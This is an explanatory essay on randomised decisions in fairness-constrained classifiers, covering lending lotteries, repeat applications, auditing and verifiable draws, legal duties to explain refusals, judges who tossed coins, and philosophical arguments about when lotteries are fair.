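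Diamond's argument applies only if it is no better for one person to win than for the other. This is true of the tied applicants in group B's middle band, but not of applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5, or of the better applicant in group A who loses to a worse one.

Even among equals, a fair chance may not be enough. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that a chance gives "surrogate satisfaction" to a claim that can't be met in full. He also discusses David Wasserman's reply that nobody can eat chances. Spiekermann argues that the allocator also owes the loser a reason after the draw, and should be able to say truthfully, "you could easily have won."

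Some lotteries with equal odds fail this test. Spiekermann imagines settling the competing claims of two 50-year-olds by the numbers they drew in a university admissions lottery decades earlier. Neither remembers the numbers, so as far as anyone knows the odds are equal. But the loser's hopes were always in vain. With a different number, he would also have studied in another city and become a rather different person. Tossing a coin at the time of the decision avoids both problems.

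By this standard, a fresh draw gives a rejected borrower a better reason than a rule based on the last digits of an account number. The borrower would be much the same person with different digits, but under the digit rule the account number had already settled the result when the borrower applied.

Some draws need less defence because no one has a claim to the outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a coin toss is a fair way to decide which team starts a match. A lender that has adopted equal opportunity would find it awkward to say that no one has a claim to a loan, because equal opportunity singles out people who would repay on the grounds that their treatment seems to matter especially. If people have a claim to a loan because they would repay it, a one-in-three chance satisfies very little of that claim.

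### Parity in the decisions themselves

Groups have a version of the same complaint, since they too may get fairness before the draw and not after it. If the lender draws one model for everybody from an even mixture of two models with opposite 10-point gaps, the average gap is zero but every set of decisions has a gap of 10 points. More applicants don't help. When the lender uses model k with probability pₖ, and that model gives a group an approval rate of rₖ, the variance of the group's rate is:

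Σₖ pₖ(rₖ − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the average rate over the draw. The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing again every month would balance the gaps over the years, but each month's applicants would still face a biased model.

With a separate draw for each of n people, whose chances are f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, the variance of the realised approval rate is:

(1/n²) × Σᵢ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

Applicants whose decision is certain add nothing to the variance of a group's error rate, and those with a 50% chance of a loan add the most. Suppose 50 people from group A apply at a small branch, in the same proportions as the whole group, and the lender uses the lottery for equalised odds. Of the 20 who would default, two are in the high band and are certain to get a loan. The other 18 each have a one-in-three chance of getting one. The false positive rate has a target of 40% and a variance of (18 × 1/3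 × 2/3)/20² = 0.01, so its standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The rate misses the target by at least 10 points in about 45% of rounds of this lottery.

This is a weaker argument against individual draws than it sounds, because much of the variation would exist without them. The mix of people who apply at a small branch also varies. If the 20 would-be defaulters are a random sample, the standard deviation is about 11 points under any rule with a 40% false positive rate, including a deterministic one. Individual draws then add no further variation, because they replace some of the luck in who applies with luck in the decision.

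*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* draws a separate threshold for each individual and requires parity only on average over each group's thresholds. The individual therefore has the stronger complaint when a lender draws separately for each applicant, while the group has the stronger complaint when the lender makes a single draw for everyone.

### When the loser asks for another draw

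Tang and Zhang favour randomised rules for equalised odds but warn about using them for high-stakes decisions. They attribute part of the problem to equalised odds itself, which is too coarse to describe what happens to individuals. They call for finer-grained definitions of fairness where individual outcomes matter.

They also describe how applicants could undo the lottery. A client whose score falls between the two thresholds could keep asking the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. If the bank owes the client only a chance at a loan, it can reply that the client has already had one. But if it agrees to each request, everyone between the thresholds who persists eventually gets a loan, and the rule becomes a fixed cut-off at the lower threshold.

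In the lending example, the looser of group A's two options is to approve everyone, so if all of its rejected applicants kept reapplying, its true and false positive rates would both rise to 100%. Group B's rates would stay at 80% and 40% however often its applicants reapplied, because its cut-off involves no draw.

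## Repeat applications, testing, reasons and appeals

A lender that decides by lottery has to handle repeat applications from people who lose, test a program that can give different answers to the same application, and explain its refusals.

### Repeat applications

Suppose each application has a chance p of approval and the lender makes a fresh draw every time. The chance of losing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one approval is:

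1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Lottery | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's middle band under demographic parity | 44% | 69% | 82% | 94% | 99.7% | 6 |
| Group A's middle and low bands under equalised odds | 33% | 56% | 70% | 87% | 98% | 8 |
| A spam filter that lets through 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

Cotter and colleagues use the example of a spam filter to show that random decisions make no sense in some settings. If the filter's errors are random, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of a message and be confident that some will arrive, even if the filter rejects each copy with 99% probability.

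Even one extra try upsets the parity between groups. If everyone who loses the draw in group B's middle band applies once more, that group's approval rate rises from 46% to 52%, while group A's stays at 46%.

The lender can prevent this by drawing one random number u per person and storing it. Storing u is better than storing the decision, because the decision can then improve with the applicant's score. An applicant with u = 0.70 loses a 44% lottery on every attempt with the same file, but gets the loan if their score rises to the high band, where the chance is 100%. If the lender instead made a fresh draw after each change, someone who had won at 44% could improve their file to a 60% chance and then lose.

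Storing an applicant's draw makes bad luck last. Someone with u = 0.99 will lose almost every lottery the lender holds. The lender could let draws expire after a year, but someone who applied annually with a 44% chance each time would then have a 94% chance of at least one approval in five years. The lender also can't stop an applicant from getting the same 94% chance in an afternoon by applying to five lenders with independent 44% lotteries.

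The lender also has to tie the draw to the person rather than the file. If it computes the draw by hashing the file, an applicant can get a new one by changing their stated income by a dollar. Cotter and colleagues describe the same weakness in a deterministic spam filter that reacts erratically to tiny changes, since a spammer can send many versions of a message that differ only in their blank spaces. A bank already has to check its customers' identities, so it can tie a draw to a person fairly easily, although a husband or wife might still apply in the other's place. An email provider can't do this because spammers can open new accounts, so it would do better to avoid chance altogether.

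### Testing and debugging

*Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that anyone can check a deterministic rule by running it themselves and comparing the answers, if the rule and its inputs are public. With a randomised rule, a different answer may come from a bug or from a different random draw.

If a programming error lowered the middle band's chance from 44% to 40%, no single decision would reveal it. An engineer who ran the program repeatedly on one test file would need about 1,200 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level.

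The lender can avoid most of this difficulty by splitting the program in two. One part computes the probability f(x), which is the same every time for a given x, so engineers can test it like any other program. The other part, only a few lines long, draws u and compares it with f(x). A single run would then reveal the error, because the first part would return 0.40 instead of 0.44. Fairlearn makes such a test possible by giving access to its probabilities.

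Outsiders usually see only decisions. Investigators who suspect discrimination sometimes submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. Under a deterministic rule, one pair with different answers is strong evidence. If a lottery gives each application a 44% chance of approval, 49% of pairs get different answers even if race plays no part. If a lender gave one race a 44% chance and another 34%, the investigators would need about 370 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while an auditor with access to f(x) would need only one.

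### What the toolkits do by default

Fairlearn's threshold optimiser is a version of the correction by Hardt and colleagues. Its prediction function takes an optional random seed, which the Fairlearn reference page lists as none by default. Unless the developer supplies a seed, two calls with the same file can therefore give different answers, as they can with the library's exponentiated-gradient method.

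Since version 0.13, the threshold optimiser has also let developers allow a gap between groups, which may reduce the need for randomisation. This option doesn't work for equalised odds, the constraint most likely to require randomisation. socialfoundations' *error_parity* package offers both a tolerance for equalised odds and a random seed.

A fixed seed is useful for testing, but it can cause serious errors in a live system. If the lender's website assesses applicants one at a time and uses the same seed for each, the random number generator restarts at the same point every time. Every applicant then gets the same u, when the developer intended a separate draw for each. If that u is above 0.44, the lender refuses everyone in the middle band until someone changes the seed.

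If the lender assesses applicants in batches, a fixed seed ties each draw to a position in the batch. Adding one applicant at the top moves everyone else down a place and changes their draws. An employee who knew the seed could also put a friend in a winning position.

For these reasons, a seed alone is a poor record. The lender should log the file as it stood, the model version, the probability f(x), the number u and the decision. A reviewer can then recompute f(x) and compare it with u without reconstructing the batch. The log costs little to store, but it contains personal data that the lender must protect, and a reviewer can't tell from it where u came from.

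### Proving that the draw was honest

A dishonest employee could repeat a lottery draw until a friend won, then log only the winning number. Publishing the program would not expose this. In an article for LSE, Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, explains that even with the full code, a reviewer can't confirm that the right person won without recreating the state of the system at the time of the draw.

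Mistakes can be as damaging as fraud. *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) uses the US diversity visa lottery, which awards the chance to apply for a green card, to argue for verifiable draws. The State Department had to void the results of the 2012 lottery because of a bug.

Cryptographers have a remedy. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) illustrates it with airport searches. The US security agency commits to a secret number before someone rolls dice in public, so it can't choose a number that cancels out the roll. The secret number and the dice together determine which travellers the agency searches. Travellers can check their own results, and if the agency cheated, they can prove it to anyone.

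A lender could adapt the method as follows:

1. It lists the day's case numbers, with the odds and a secret number for each applicant. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, which doesn't reveal the entry but would no longer match if the lender changed it.
2. It waits for a public random number that it named in advance and can't control.
3. A published formula turns the applicant's secret, the case number and the public number into u.
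4. The lender shows each applicant their own entry, so that they can check the fingerprint and recompute u.

The public number can come from sources other than dice. Educated Guesswork describes how the IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, uses numbers such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee.

The main drawback is that applicants have to wait for the public number instead of getting an instant answer. The check also covers only the draw. A lender could run an honest lottery with the wrong odds, and applicants who see their own entry can't tell whether 44% was right. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) addresses this wider problem, showing how computational tools could be used to redesign the visa lottery and help verify that automated decisions follow legal and policy choices.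 The article adds that regulators or the public can check selected properties of a system without seeing its code or data, so a lender wouldn't have to publish its model to prove that it applied the model faithfully.

### What to tell someone who lost

A short, truthful letter to a rejected applicant in group B's middle band could read: "Your score put you in a range where we approve 44% of applicants by random draw. You were not selected in the draw. We approve everyone in the next range up." It is less clear whether such a letter would satisfy the law.

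In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Typical reasons include insufficient income or a short credit history.

For someone who lost the draw, such reasons explain why the lender didn't approve them outright, but not why it refused them when 110 of the 250 people with the same score got a loan. If the notice has to give the reasons that decided the case, the draw seems to be one of them, and a notice that lists only income and credit history is misleading. This is an inference from the rules, not settled law, and a lender might reply that the rules concern only the factors it assessed in the file. It is also uncertain whether "you lost a random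 draw" counts as a specific reason, since it gives the applicant nothing to correct or improve.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in case C-203/22, described in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the customer to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied. The description must be clear enough for the customer to understand which of their personal data Dun & Bradstreet Austria used, and how.

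According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, it is not enough to hand over the algorithm or to give abstract explanations and general principles. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

The ruling doesn't deal with lotteries, but a lender would probably have to disclose a draw and its odds if the draw is part of the procedure actually applied. A list of 100 models and their weights would hardly be intelligible. The suggested comparison works well for someone in group B's middle band, who would certainly have been approved in the high band and rejected in the low band.

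Explaining what would have changed the result works much less well for group A under equalised odds. Its middle and low bands both have a one-in-three chance of a loan, so moving up from low to middle would not have improved an applicant's chances. A refused middle-band applicant would have got a loan if they had been in group B, where the middle band always gets one. A lender may be reluctant to put that in a letter. If it claims that the odds are a trade secret, it must give them to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

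Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A draw that settled the outcome would plausibly be a main element, though that too is an inference.

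Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the one that classifies them, which could delay the right's practical effect. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for many automated credit decisions the GDPR may matter more.

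An applicant whose letter mentions a lottery also learns that it may be worth trying again, so a lender that explains its draws needs to store them.

### Odds that depend on race or sex

Many of the rules described so far base the decision partly on the applicant's group. The Fairlearn user guide's page *Threshold optimizer* warns that separate rules for each group could arguably amount to disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law. Both terms broadly mean treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex, rather than applying a neutral rule that happens to affect one group more.

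The guide's example of predicting hospital readmission under equalised odds between racial groups shows how large the differences can be. For each patient, the fitted rule randomly decides whether to ignore the score. If it ignores the score, it predicts readmission with probability 0.511. The table gives the results for five of the six categories in the data, with the guide's labels.

| Patient's recorded race | Chance that the rule ignores the score | Chance of a readmission prediction with the lowest scores |
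|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44.5% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 31.1% | 16% |
| African American | 10.7% | 5% |
| Caucasian | 7.1% | 4% |
| Other | 0% | 0% |

The rule ignores the score most often for Asian patients because the model predicts readmission best for them, and equalised odds requires the rule to do worse for them than the model does. For an Asian patient with the highest possible score, the rule has a 22% chance of predicting no readmission. If the hospital used the predictions to arrange follow-up care, it would find that hard to justify to the patient. Fairlearn cautions that giving people a minimum chance of a positive prediction, regardless of their features, is unacceptable in some applications.

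The legal problem remains without the lottery, and can become more visible. Under the lottery for demographic parity, a middle-band applicant has no chance of a loan in group A and a 44% chance in group B. If the lender replaces the lottery with a fixed cut-off that accepts all of group B's middle band, the difference grows from 44 percentage points to 100.

US credit law generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex in deciding on a loan. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 against an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on statistics about risk. Neither rule was written with lotteries in mind, but a court that rejects a separate cut-off for each race would probably also reject separate odds. A lender could argue that it uses group membership to reduce inequality, and legal systems differ in how far they allow this. The argument is weakest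 where the correction makes decisions worse for one group without improving them for any other.

Kroll and colleagues observe that automated decisions may complicate the existing doctrines. Training under a fairness constraint is an example. The reductions method doesn't need the applicant's group to make a decision, so two people with the same file can have the same odds whatever their group. This weakens the charge of direct discrimination, although the developer has still used race or sex to choose the model.

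The lender also pays for it in accuracy or in data. Suppose it knows only the three score bands and gives each band the same chance of a loan in both groups, with h for high, m for middle and l for low. The gap in approval rates is:

(0.46h + 0.24m + 0.30l) − (0.35h + 0.25m + 0.40l) = 0.11h − 0.01m − 0.10l

If a higher band never has worse odds than a lower one, this is zero only when h, m and l are equal. The lender would then have to approve everyone, refuse everyone or hold one lottery for all 2,000 applicants. To do better without asking about group membership, it needs other information about the applicants.

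### Reviewing a lost draw

When a refused applicant appeals, a reviewer can check whether the file was correct, whether the odds were correctly worked out from it and whether the draw was honest. If the lender has stored u, the random number drawn for the applicant, the reviewer can correct errors without a new draw. Suppose the lender missed part of an applicant's income and wrongly put them in group B's low band, with no chance of a loan. If the correct band is the middle one, the chance becomes 44%, and the applicant gets the loan if u is 0.44 or less. The reviewer can handle new evidence, such as a better-paid job, in the same way.

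Offering appellants a new draw would bring back the problem of repeat applications, because only people who lost the first draw will ask for another. Approving appellants because they seem deserving would make the problem worse, since people who didn't appeal have the same score.

An applicant may object that a review is meaningless if it can't overturn an unlucky draw. The GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions and obtain human intervention, and the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the explanation of a decision as a means to understand and challenge it. A reviewer who confirms that the file and the odds were correct and that the draw was carried out properly has arguably answered the challenge, but the ruling also leaves this question open.

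The reviewer shouldn't settle a close appeal by tossing a coin. Courts have punished judges for this, even when little was at stake. *Weird cases* (2014), published by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal defence solicitors, quotes the English judge Lord Justice Diplock, who said in 1964 that a judge "must not spin a coin or consult an astrologer".

Alan Friess, a New York City criminal court judge, let a repeat offender in a pickpocketing case toss a coin to decide the sentence. According to Time, heads meant 30 days in jail and tails meant 20, and the coin came up tails. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, reports that the state's judicial conduct commission barred Friess from office. The commission wrote, "A court of law is not a game of chance," and said the public could expect judges to weigh the matter and give reasoned rulings. Friess had already received a censure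 for inviting a murder suspect to stay overnight after releasing her without bail.

In Virginia, Judge James Michael Shull twice tossed a coin because two parents couldn't agree on who would have their child for the better part of a holiday. Shull said he wanted to encourage them to settle the matter themselves, and that neither had objected. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that such a toss suggests courts decide serious matters without regard to evidence or law. It could also make it harder for the parties to accept the ruling, and it "subjected our justice system to ridicule".

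The court removed Shull from office only partly because of the coin toss. In another case, Shull had twice directed a woman with a history of mental illness to lower her trousers in the courtroom to show a wound, and the court considered this even worse than the coin toss. Shull had also telephoned a hospital for evidence without involving the parties.

The case of Helen Brown, a Michigan judge, is a better test of the objection to chance. A father and the maternal grandparents disagreed about who would have two children on Christmas Eve and Christmas Day. Brown urged them to agree, found their arguments equally compelling and ordered a coin toss. The state's Supreme Court censured Brown, who also faced an unrelated charge. Samaha considers the toss perfectly rational on the facts known, since the alternative was probably a questionable tiebreaker, such as a preference for older couples.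 Samaha also warns that a complete ban on chance encourages judges to claim a certainty they don't have. A lender's reviewers could do the same and invent a reason for every refusal.

The disciplinary bodies objected mainly that judges owe the parties a decision on the evidence and that coin tosses damage public respect for courts. Lenders have no such general duty, but a lender's reviewer has much the same role as a judge, because the applicant has asked for a decision on the merits of a complaint. The original lottery is different if the lender set the odds in advance and applied them to everyone in the band.

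Courts accept lotteries of that kind. Most assign cases to judges at random, which, as Samaha notes, partly randomises the outcomes because judges differ. Some US states let courts divide jointly owned land into plots of similar value and allocate them by lot. Samaha found it nearly impossible to locate a case in which a court struck down an official decision for being deliberately random. A federal judge did take seriously a complaint that the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War had not been random enough.

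## When a lottery is a fair way to decide

Courts let landowners divide a plot by lot, but they have punished judges for tossing coins to decide where children spend a holiday. Philosophers who defend lotteries also do so only for some decisions, usually those in which several people have an equally good claim to something only one of them can have, such as a kidney. They disagree about how much further the defence extends.

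### Claims and chances

Diamond used a kidney example to suggest that a coin toss can be better than a direct choice even when the outcomes are equally good. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) also argues that counting only total benefit is not enough, and he uses the problem to work out what fairness is.

Broome's theory, set out more fully in 1990, is about claims. A person has a claim to a good when a reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, the philosopher Christian Piller gives the example of ill people, who have a claim to see a doctor. A need alone is not enough to create a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion. Claims can also come from rights, gratitude or, in hiring, merit.

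For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction. If the good is divisible, like a cake, the claimants can split it. An indivisible good, such as a kidney, is one that people can't share without destroying its value. Saunders points out that two people can share even a parking space by using it on alternate days.

When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives them equal chances, but only one gets the kidney. Broome therefore considers a lottery fairer than just giving the kidney to one of them, but less fair than wasting it. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) also argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the larger number outweighs the unfairness.

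Many readers take Broome's phrase "surrogate satisfaction" to mean that a chance at the kidney is a substitute for the kidney itself, which Piller considers a misreading. Piller thinks a lottery partly satisfies the requirement to treat people equally but does nothing to satisfy the loser's claim to the kidney. Saunders, by contrast, thinks a chance is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have one than not.

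If Piller is right, a borrower who loses a fair draw has been treated equally but has received none of what they had a claim to. The lender needs a good reason to leave that claim unmet, and the usual reason is scarcity. Piller notes that if a decision-maker can satisfy either every claim or none, both options are equally fair, but it should obviously satisfy them all.

### What a lottery keeps out

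In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone defines a lottery as a process whose particular outcome nobody can predict from the available information. He defends lotteries because no reason of any kind affects the draw, so favouritism and corruption can't affect it either. He calls this the "sanitizing effect". His *Three Arguments for Lotteries* traces three common defences of lotteries to this effect: that reasons sometimes run out, that lotteries are fair, and that they improve incentives.

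A lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. According to a review of *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone recommends lotteries when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones. People can disagree about whether this is true of a real programme. Al Hashmi's *Lotteries and Immigration* argues that selecting immigrants by lot is not an ideal way to achieve unbiased decisions, fairness or diversity.

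Saunders distinguishes a fair lottery from a just one. A lottery is fair if everyone in it has an equal chance, and just if it is an appropriate way to settle the conflict. Tossing a fair coin between two people with very unequal claims is fair but not just.

Saunders wrote after Brighton and Hove council in England caused an outcry by allocating school places by lottery. Selecting children by ability or need can't separate those whose claims are equal, and an auction would favour rich parents. Homes near good schools tend to cost more, so giving places to whoever lives nearest would partly select for wealth. A "natural lottery", in which some unpredictable event settles the matter, is acceptable only if nobody can tell in advance whom it will favour, so distance doesn't qualify.

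A fair way of choosing between equal candidates also cannot depend on race. Suppose a school with one place and two equally good applicants always picks the white child over the black child. Saunders argues that the black child can reasonably reject this rule. Someone might defend it by saying that each child had the same chance of being white before birth, but Saunders replies that the children are already particular people.

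### When one claim is stronger

Exactly equal claims are rare, but Broome extends the argument to unequal ones. Broome imagines two equally hungry people, one of whom then becomes very slightly less needy, and thinks it implausible that this person's fair chance of the food would drop at once from 50% to zero. A weighted lottery avoids this drop by giving people with stronger claims better odds. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) describes a version in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim, so claims of strength 3 and 1 give chances of 75% and 25%.

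The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about 1,000 times as much as a little finger, a weighted lottery would give the medicine to the person with the injured finger about once in 1,000 draws. Hooker sees no reason to run even that risk. Stone goes further and holds that whoever has the stronger claim should get the good, which rules out weighted lotteries altogether.

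Piller accepts Hooker's verdict on very unequal claims but denies that it refutes Broome. Without a lottery, the person with the weaker claim unfairly loses their chance, but with one, the weaker claim may win, which is unfair to the person with the stronger claim. Piller compares claims that would get chances of 51% and 49% in a lottery with claims that would get 90% and 10%.

A rough measure of the danger in holding a lottery is the chance that the weaker claim wins multiplied by the gap between the claims. For the nearly equal claims (51 and 49), this is 0.49 × 2, or about 1. For the unequal ones (90 and 10), it is 0.10 × 80, or 8. Without a lottery, the weaker claimant would give up a 49% chance of winning in the first case but only a 10% chance in the second. The case for a weighted lottery is therefore strong when claims are close and weakens as they diverge. Broome's theory leaves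 to judgement how far apart claims must be before a lottery should no longer be held.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise the practical objection that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate and that a lottery with the wrong ones is unfair. It is hard to say, for example, how much stronger a claim to keep an arm is than a claim to keep a finger. Piller would give the arm a chance somewhere between 75% and 98%, and suggests picking a number in that range at random and holding the lottery at those odds. This doesn't solve the problem, because if every number in the range is equally likely, the two draws together are equivalent to a single lottery at 86.5%, so whoever chooses the range has also chosen the weights.

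### The coin in a classifier

These arguments support a lottery most clearly under three conditions:

- The people in the draw have equal claims, or the decision-maker can't tell whose claim is stronger.
- The good is indivisible, and there isn't enough for everyone.
- The odds are public, and they are either the same for everyone or better for people with stronger claims.

The draw in a fairness-constrained classifier often meets none of these conditions. It is also meant to do something different, which is to make one group's rates match another's. When a draw meets none of the conditions, the reasons ordinary lotteries are fair don't apply to it, and the lender must defend it some other way. The table compares several decisions, using the lending example with three score bands.

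| Decision | Claims of the people in the draw | Too little for everyone? | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kidney for two similar patients | Equal or nearly equal | Yes | The same, or weighted by claim |
| Places at a popular school | Equal | Yes | The same |
| Loans under demographic parity | Equal, as far as the score shows | Not necessarily | 44% in group B's middle band, zero in group A's |
| Loans under equalised odds | Unequal: 50% of the middle band would repay, but only 20% of the low band | Not necessarily | One in three for both bands in group A, no draw in group B |
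| Release on bail under equalised odds | Unequal, because risks differ | Usually not | Depend on the group |

The lottery for demographic parity comes closest to the classic case. The 250 people in group B's middle band all look alike to the lender. If the lender had money for only 920 loans, 460 for each group, loans would also be scarce. But a lender with more money turns away 140 people in that band only to match group A's rate.

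Loans are also easier to divide than kidneys. If each loan is for £1,000, the 110 winners borrow £110,000 in total. The lender could instead lend £440 to each of the 250. Group B would receive the same amount of money, but its approval rate, which demographic parity is based on, would rise to 60%. Dividing the money makes no sense if the loan is for something that costs £1,000, but the lender should at least consider it before drawing lots.

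Equalised odds is much harder to defend in this way. Group A has to enter the draw because its scores are more accurate, but a person's claim to a loan is no weaker because the lender can assess it more accurately. Broome leaves open where claims come from, so members of group B might have stronger claims because of past discrimination, but this draw gives them nothing.

The draw also has little sanitising effect. It excludes the score, which is a good reason for telling apart the 540 people in group A's two lower bands. But group membership, the reason an impartial lottery should exclude, determines who has to enter the draw. A lender can't defend this by calling group membership a matter of luck, for the same reason that the school can't.

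Even equal odds would not justify deciding bail by lottery. Releasing one defendant doesn't normally require a court to detain another, and each is entitled to an assessment of their own case. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice. Every student gets the same treatment, so the marking is fair in Broome's comparative sense, but the students still have a serious complaint because the teacher ignored their work. A defendant detained by lottery could likewise complain that the court ignored their case.

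### Scarce places and uncertain claims

When goods are really scarce, the usual practice is to rank people with a model and give the goods to those at the top. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that this is often unfair because people just below the cut-off get no chance, although their claims may be almost as strong as those of people just above it.

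A fixed cut-off also treats the ranking as more certain than it is. In one large set of US census data, 95% of people share their recorded features with both high earners and low earners, so no model using those features can reliably separate the two groups. A mistake can then recur when several employers use the same model, or when one refusal weakens a person's next application.

Jain and colleagues draw two requirements from Broome's theory: people with stronger claims must have better odds, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Their basic method fills one place at a time, giving each remaining person a chance equal to their share of the remaining claims. Suppose three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there are two places. The first draw gives them chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the person with the strongest claim wins, the other two have chances of 75% and 25%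 in the second draw. Over both draws, the three people's chances of getting a place are 92%, 78% and 29%.

If the strength of people's claim to a loan depends on how likely they are to repay, neither of the lender's lotteries would be fair. The lottery for demographic parity gives group B's low band no chance, although a quarter of that band would repay. The lottery for equalised odds gives people with unequal claims the same chance.

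To answer Hooker, Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. The decision-maker gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. In one simulation, the partial lottery reduced the expected benefit by 2% but cut the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by more than 20%, when there were more than two decision-makers.

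In their main case study, Jain and colleagues use Swiss records from 2003 to allocate help such as training and job-search programmes. They assume that people's claims to help depend on how long they would stay unemployed without it, and that the programmes are meant for people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The data cover 78,294 people who received no help, 44% of whom stayed unemployed that long. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 80% of the records, tested them on the rest and gave places to a quarter of the people.

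With no lottery, an average of 63.3% of places went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. Jain and colleagues then gave half the places to the top eighth of the ranking and allocated the other half by lottery among the next quarter. The share going to people who stayed unemployed that long fell by only about 0.8 percentage points, or about 30 of the roughly 3,900 places in the test data.

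Another version enters people in a lottery when models disagree about them. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models of the same kind, each on a random half of the training data. Everyone selected by all 11 models got a place. People selected by only some of the models entered a lottery, weighted by the share of models that selected them. The table compares this with a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off.

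| Kind of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Success rate: no lottery | Success rate: lottery by disagreement | Success rate: lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With decision trees, the 11 models disagree so much that a lottery allocates nearly three-quarters of the places, yet the success rate falls by only 1.4 points. Much of the original ranking's apparent precision therefore did little to raise the success rate.

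A variant for unusual people is less convincing. It flags people unlike most of those in the training data, takes any places the ranking would have given them, and allocates those places by a lottery in which everyone flagged has an equal chance. In the Swiss data it flagged about 20% of people, but only 1% to 3% of places went into their lottery. Each of them therefore had a chance of about 1% to 4%, compared with 25% for people in general. The lottery spreads a few places more evenly but does little to satisfy an unusual person's claim.

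Jain and colleagues suggest that the lost benefit may not be real, because the predictions are so uncertain. The recorded outcomes do show a loss, though it is usually small. A bigger weakness is the assumption about claims, since the people who would stay unemployed longest aren't necessarily the ones a training course would help most.

The argument covers many uses of machine learning, including job interviews and medical treatment, but Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because defendants don't compete with each other. The argument also gives little support to using a lottery to achieve equalised odds, because Jain and colleagues' lottery weights depend on claims and uncertainty, not on matching error rates between groups.

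### Odds that rise smoothly with merit

Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council, use partial lotteries. They typically accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw among the rest with equal odds. One motive is to save the time panels spend trying to distinguish between proposals of almost the same quality.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) show in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that this design moves the problem to the edges of the middle group. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal one more point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one in three. In real data from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences,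 changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs.

Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of selection rise in a straight line with the score u:

p = w × u + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The slope w determines how steeply a candidate's chance rises with merit. The funder then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In one example with four candidates, two awards, w = 2 and b = −0.6, the weakest candidate has no chance and the strongest is certain to win. The two in the middle, with scores of 0.4 and 0.7, have chances of 20% and 80%.

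Suppose each score is the average of four reviews, and one reviewer raises their mark for the 0.4 candidate by 0.1. That candidate's average rises to 0.425. After b falls slightly to keep the total at two awards, their chance is 22.5% and the other candidate's is 77.5%.

A gentle slope makes the odds more stable, but it also means that weaker candidates are selected more often. Goldberg and colleagues prove that when a funder accepts k of n candidates, the worst-case loss of quality is at most 1/(1 − k/n) times the lowest that any equally smooth rule can guarantee. If the funder accepts a quarter of candidates, the worst-case loss is at most a third more than that minimum.

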